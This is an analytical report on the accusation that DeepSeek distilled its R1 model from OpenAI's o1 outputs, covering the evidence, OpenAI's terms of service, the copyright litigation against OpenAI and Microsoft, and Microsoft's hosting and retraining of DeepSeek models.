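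The researchers tested the method on seven models known to have been distilled from R1. It picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven. In a stricter test of whether distillation had happened, it detected six of the seven, and it gave no false positives when the researchers removed R1 from the list.

However, the seven correct answers fell to zero when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces. This is a serious limitation for the accusation against DeepSeek, because OpenAI hides o1's full traces from outsiders.

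Rawat and colleagues nevertheless tried the method on R1 itself. o1 ranked near the top of the possible teachers, along with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in November 2024. They also looked for a trait of o1 and its successor o3, which use unusual characters and symbols more often than other models do. The researchers replaced these characters in o1's answers with plain-text codes and measured how much harder the answers became for R1 to predict, again relative to a reference. The effect was 0.937 for R1, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for four small models that the researchers had trained on o1's outputs.

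The numbers are not directly comparable because the researchers used an earlier version of each small model as its reference, but for R1 they used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller base model. A distant reference can inflate the result. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the effect was 0.32 with a close relative as the reference and 0.83 with the much older GPT-2 XL. Using a base model as the reference can also cause the method to misidentify the teacher. In one check on instruction-tuned Llama models, it cut the accuracy from 100% to zero.

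The candidates did not include GPT-4 or GPT-4o either. o1 may have ranked highly because it writes like those older models, whose answers DeepSeek's base model had seen on the web. However, the researchers expect their method to underrate o1 because its traces are hidden, so its high rank is not easy to dismiss.

One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work. But the researchers published their code, and their tests also raised the possibility that R1 had influenced OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They describe all these results as "a preliminary exploration". The finding about R1 is the most specific technical sign so far that R1 may have learned from o1, but it is too uncertain to support an accusation by itself.

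### What DeepSeek has not disclosed

DeepSeek could reduce the uncertainty by documenting its data more fully. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. The assessors found that DeepSeek had given some account of V3's data but had not fully explained what data it acquired to turn V3 into R1. Deliberate distillation would be most likely during those stages.

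The assessors gave DeepSeek credit for describing its synthetic data, meaning data generated by models. But they quoted a passage from the January paper in which DeepSeek listed "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers" among the ways it had collected cold-start data. DeepSeek did not name those models. The revised version improves on this by naming R1-Zero and V3, but it still doesn't identify the "LLM" in step 3.

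DeepSeek has said that it licenses some data from third parties, but Stanford CRFM found no information about who they are. A supplier could have used ChatGPT to write examples without telling DeepSeek. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by a researcher who published a critique of the Nature article, complains more broadly that DeepSeek did not explain where its data came from or how it collected it, even in 83 pages of supplementary material.

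DeepSeek seems at one point to have meant to publish its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data as well. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* says the company is releasing the data to the public, but gives the address as "xxx". It also says the company uploaded the data as an attachment during the review, so the referees may have seen examples that the public has not.

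## Were OpenAI and Microsoft hypocritical?

Critics accused OpenAI of objecting to something it had done itself. Some were surprised that Microsoft would sell a model it reportedly suspected was built on its partner's output. The charge against OpenAI is partly fair. OpenAI can distinguish DeepSeek's alleged conduct from its own, but only if it complains that DeepSeek broke a contract, rather than that it stole property. Microsoft broke no known rule by hosting R1, although it stood to profit whatever the investigation found. Both charges affect only the companies' standing to complain, and the accusation against DeepSeek could be true even if both companies were hypocritical.

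### Did OpenAI do the same thing itself?

404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* argued that OpenAI had gathered its own data largely in an "unauthorized manner", the phrase Bloomberg had used about the DeepSeek-linked group, and was now "complaining about the very practices by which it has built its company". It added that OpenAI had in some cases broken the terms of service of those it took data from. If that is right, OpenAI can't answer the charge of hypocrisy just by pointing out that DeepSeek broke a contract.

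Windows Central's *OpenAI and Microsoft ironically accuse DeepSeek of copyright infringement* was milder. It listed the news organisations that had sued OpenAI over training data, beginning with The New York Times in December 2023, but concluded that the irony did not excuse DeepSeek.

OpenAI says it was entitled to use the text it trained on. A spokesman said the company used "publicly available data, in a manner grounded in fair use", according to NPR's *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025). Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. By contrast, OpenAI says DeepSeek's employees broke the terms of a private service and hid who they were.

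### What OpenAI's terms forbade

Since 31 January 2024, OpenAI has had separate terms for individual ChatGPT users and for businesses and developers, including API customers, according to its *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates*. The business terms matter more here because the activity Microsoft reportedly noticed was on the API.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) forbid customers to use output to develop AI models "that compete with our products and services". The terms make two exceptions. Customers may train models that classify or organise data, if they keep those models to themselves, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. R1 fits neither exception. The terms also forbid customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), the consumer terms dated 11 December 2024, similarly ban using output to develop competing models, and also forbid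 users to extract output automatically or get round rate limits.

If DeepSeek used an API account to collect training data for R1, it broke OpenAI's terms, assuming the 2023 version still applied that autumn.

The same terms make it hard for OpenAI to argue that DeepSeek stole its property. Customers own the output they receive, and OpenAI assigns them "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in it. An answer that a model writes by itself may have no copyright, because American law requires a human author. If it does have one, OpenAI has assigned it to the customer. OpenAI would therefore struggle to bring a copyright claim against a customer for training on answers to the customer's own questions, though it could still claim breach of contract.

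OpenAI nevertheless described its measures against distillation as protecting "our IP", in a statement that Windows Central reprinted. That description suits the model's weights and OpenAI's secret methods better than it suits the answers. (A trade-secret claim, which Toner raised as a possibility, would be one way to make the case.)

A contract also binds only those who agree to it. Hartford's blog post *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, which is not a legal opinion, argued that OpenAI's restrictions stop applying to output once a user has shared it. On that reading, DeepSeek did not break OpenAI's terms by training its base model on web pages that contained ChatGPT's answers.

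If DeepSeek bought access from one of the unauthorised resellers that OpenAI pointed to in 2026, the reseller may have been the only one to accept OpenAI's terms.

### How much of the distinction survives?

The argument that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their own defence would help DeepSeek too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained it at a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He said copyright protects the expression in a book, but a reader who remembers that Shakespeare wrote about two teenagers in love has taken only an idea. If that reasoning allows a model to learn from newspapers, it also allows another model to learn from ChatGPT's answers.

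That leaves OpenAI with the breach of contract and the alleged evasion. These are real differences, since an API customer must accept OpenAI's terms to open an account, while a crawler can often read a public web page without agreeing to anything. But they concern how DeepSeek got the text, so they don't support a general objection to training on someone else's work without permission, which is what much of the public complaint about DeepSeek sounded like.

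At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that "things can fall apart" if American rules about training data were not competitive with the rest of the world's. OpenAI therefore wants wide freedom to train on other people's text while restricting how others use its own. Publishers have good reason to find this one-sided, although it involves no legal contradiction.

### The copyright cases in late 2026

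OpenAI's fair use defence was still undecided when the main case reached its latest stage. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reported that on 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions by ChatGPT in 20 million chat logs, and the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken by OpenAI. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things.

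In March, Stein approved a schedule that made the last briefs due on 6 November and set no hearing date, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). A ruling for The New York Times could "wreak havoc" on the AI industry's business models, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), while a ruling for OpenAI and Microsoft could weaken publishers' control over their content.

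Some of the claims go beyond text on the open web. Stein let a group of authors pursue an allegation that OpenAI downloaded their books from "shadow libraries", or online collections of pirated books, according to *Judge Lets Authors' Download and Output Claims Proceed Against OpenAI* from the news aggregator Particle News. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over their messages about deleted training datasets, Law360 reported. If the authors prove their allegation, the phrase "publicly available data" will have made OpenAI's sources sound more legitimate than they were.

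Microsoft is a defendant too, although Stein has limited the case against it. *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reports that on 6 August 2026 Stein refused to let The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in OpenAI's training, because they had not justified changing their theory so late.

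The federal government has also intervened. In a filing on 1 September, the United States (2026) warned that a misunderstanding of fair use would thwart creative and scientific progress, and cited work by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A week later, three federal agencies issued their advisory against Chinese distillation. The government's two positions, like OpenAI's, are legally compatible, but both favour American AI companies.

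If OpenAI loses in court, its critics can say that it broke the law to train its models, whereas the best-supported complaint against DeepSeek is that it broke a contract. If OpenAI wins, the legal part of the hypocrisy charge will be much weaker, though writers may still object that OpenAI didn't ask their permission.

### Should Microsoft have waited?

The press was gentler with Microsoft. BGR's *Microsoft Just Added DeepSeek R1 To Azure AI Foundry And GitHub* called the listing "surprisingly sudden" and noted that it came despite OpenAI's claim about its data. A harsher critic could say that Microsoft was selling R1 a few months after its own researchers reportedly raised the alarm about the API activity. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available* also repeated DeepSeek's description of the model as "cost-efficient", even though the suspected distillation might have been one reason it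 was cheap to build.

Microsoft's main defence is that R1's licence allowed the release. Its catalogue page, *DeepSeek-R1*, lists the model under the open-source MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it without paying DeepSeek. Microsoft needed no special agreement with DeepSeek, and other cloud companies could have offered R1 if Microsoft had not.

However, DeepSeek could license only what it had the right to license. If R1 contained OpenAI's trade secrets, the MIT licence would not necessarily protect a company that had reason to know this. OpenAI is not known to have made such a claim against Microsoft.

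The catalogue page also describes R1 as managed by Microsoft with "no third-party dependencies", which implies that customers' prompts do not go to DeepSeek. That is a good answer to worries about privacy, but the charge of hypocrisy is about where R1's abilities came from.

Microsoft could also argue that investigating accounts is separate from listing a model. The two were separate in practice, but Microsoft stood to benefit whatever the investigation found. Azure would have had a popular model early if DeepSeek was cleared. Otherwise, Azure would still have sold the model in the meantime, and Microsoft's partner OpenAI would have had a stronger complaint. Microsoft's price list includes R1 among the models it charges for. Microsoft also took a risk, because a cheap competitor to o1 could reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI. But R1's weights were already public, so refusing to host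 it would have done little to protect OpenAI.

No public rule required Microsoft to wait. No court had found against DeepSeek, and OpenAI was still "reviewing indications". Microsoft says that models it sells directly go through an internal review based on its Responsible AI standards and come with documentation of their risks and limitations. Nothing in that description concerns where a model's training data came from.

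Microsoft kept offering R1 in its catalogue despite the model's poor safety record. By 2026, R1's page carried a warning that Microsoft and outside researchers had found it "less aligned than other models", with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. Microsoft recommended using its content filter with the model. It could have delayed the listing out of consideration for OpenAI, but chose not to.

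### Microsoft's later dealings with DeepSeek

Microsoft then released a modified version of R1, called MAI-DS-R1, under its own name. It became available on GitHub on 17 April 2025 (GitHub, 2025), a day after the House committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation.

Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes how the company modified R1. Microsoft collected about 110,000 safety-related questions and 350,000 multilingual ones on topics where users had reported bias. It had R1 write reasoning and answers for them, then trained R1 further on the results. This was itself a form of distillation, with R1 as both teacher and student, and R1's licence allowed it.

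One aim of Microsoft's project was to reduce restrictions that matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. On a test of topics that R1 tended to censor, the share of uncensored answers rose from 30.7% to 99.3%. The model also became harder to misuse, with the success rate of harmful requests in a test falling from 44.1% to 20.9%, and that of requests involving copyright violations from 75.0% to 26.3%. Its score on the AIME 2024 math test did not change. Microsoft was willing to change how R1 handled political topics and copyrighted text, but its description of the project does not mention the accusation that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs.

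Three weeks later Smith told the Senate that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app and did not carry it in the company's app store. His reasons, as Alper reported for Reuters, were "data going back to China" and content associated with Chinese propaganda, and neither concerned distillation. According to a summary of the hearing by Tiber Creek Group (2025), he distinguished the app from the model, which he said developers could analyse and rid of harmful side effects. This position is consistent, because the app sends users' data to DeepSeek, whereas Azure runs the model on Microsoft's machines, and Microsoft had just shown that further training could remove much of the censorship.

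Microsoft kept adding DeepSeek's models. It introduced V3.2 on 15 December 2025 at $1.68 per million output tokens (Microsoft, 2025). V4 Flash followed on 30 April 2026 at $4.12, according to *Introducing DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro in Microsoft Foundry* (Savage, 2026). The table combines these announcements with Microsoft's catalogue pages *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, its June 2026 retirement schedule and its list of retired models.

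| Model | Status in Microsoft's catalogue |
|---|---|
| R1 | Listed January 2025; due to retire 13 August 2026 |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Released April 2025; retired 27 February 2026 |
| V3.2 | Added December 2025; current in June 2026 |
| V4 Flash | Added April 2026; newer version in preview in August |
| V4 Pro | Generally available in November 2026 |

When Microsoft retired MAI-DS-R1, it suggested that customers switch to any DeepSeek model in the catalogue.

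The charge against Microsoft is stronger for these later models than for R1. When Microsoft released R1 in January 2025, the suspicion had been public for a day. Microsoft added V4 Flash eleven weeks after OpenAI's memo accused DeepSeek of free-riding. It was still selling V4 Pro in late November 2026, after three federal agencies had named DeepSeek and The Information had reported that DeepSeek trained a different model on GPT-6 Astra.

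Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, and described the borrowing as mutual. Microsoft may be among them, since it trained a small model called Microsoft-Decision-1 from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, according to a third-party catalogue, AI Router's *MAI DS R1*. The practice shows that American companies benefit from Chinese work, but building on an open-weights model within its licence differs from unauthorised distillation because the developer has the owner's permission.

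### Why didn't OpenAI sue?

On 3 February 2025, less than a week after OpenAI made its accusation, Altman told reporters in Tokyo that OpenAI had "no plans to sue DeepSeek right now." He said the company would concentrate on building great products and was happy to have another competitor, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI's Altman says 'no plans' to sue China's DeepSeek*. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft is publicly known to have sued DeepSeek or to have published the findings of the investigation that Bloomberg reported.

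The absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence about whether the accusation is true. OpenAI's 2023 business terms require the parties to try to settle a dispute informally for 60 days and then send most claims to an arbitrator, so a claim for damages might never have reached a court. OpenAI could have asked a judge to stop unauthorised use of its service, but it had reportedly already blocked the suspected accounts.

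A claim for damages might also have been worth little. The terms generally limit a customer's liability to what it paid OpenAI over the previous twelve months. Wilful misconduct is an exception, but OpenAI would have had to prove it, along with who was behind the accounts and what they did with the output. That would probably have required showing its evidence to DeepSeek's lawyers.
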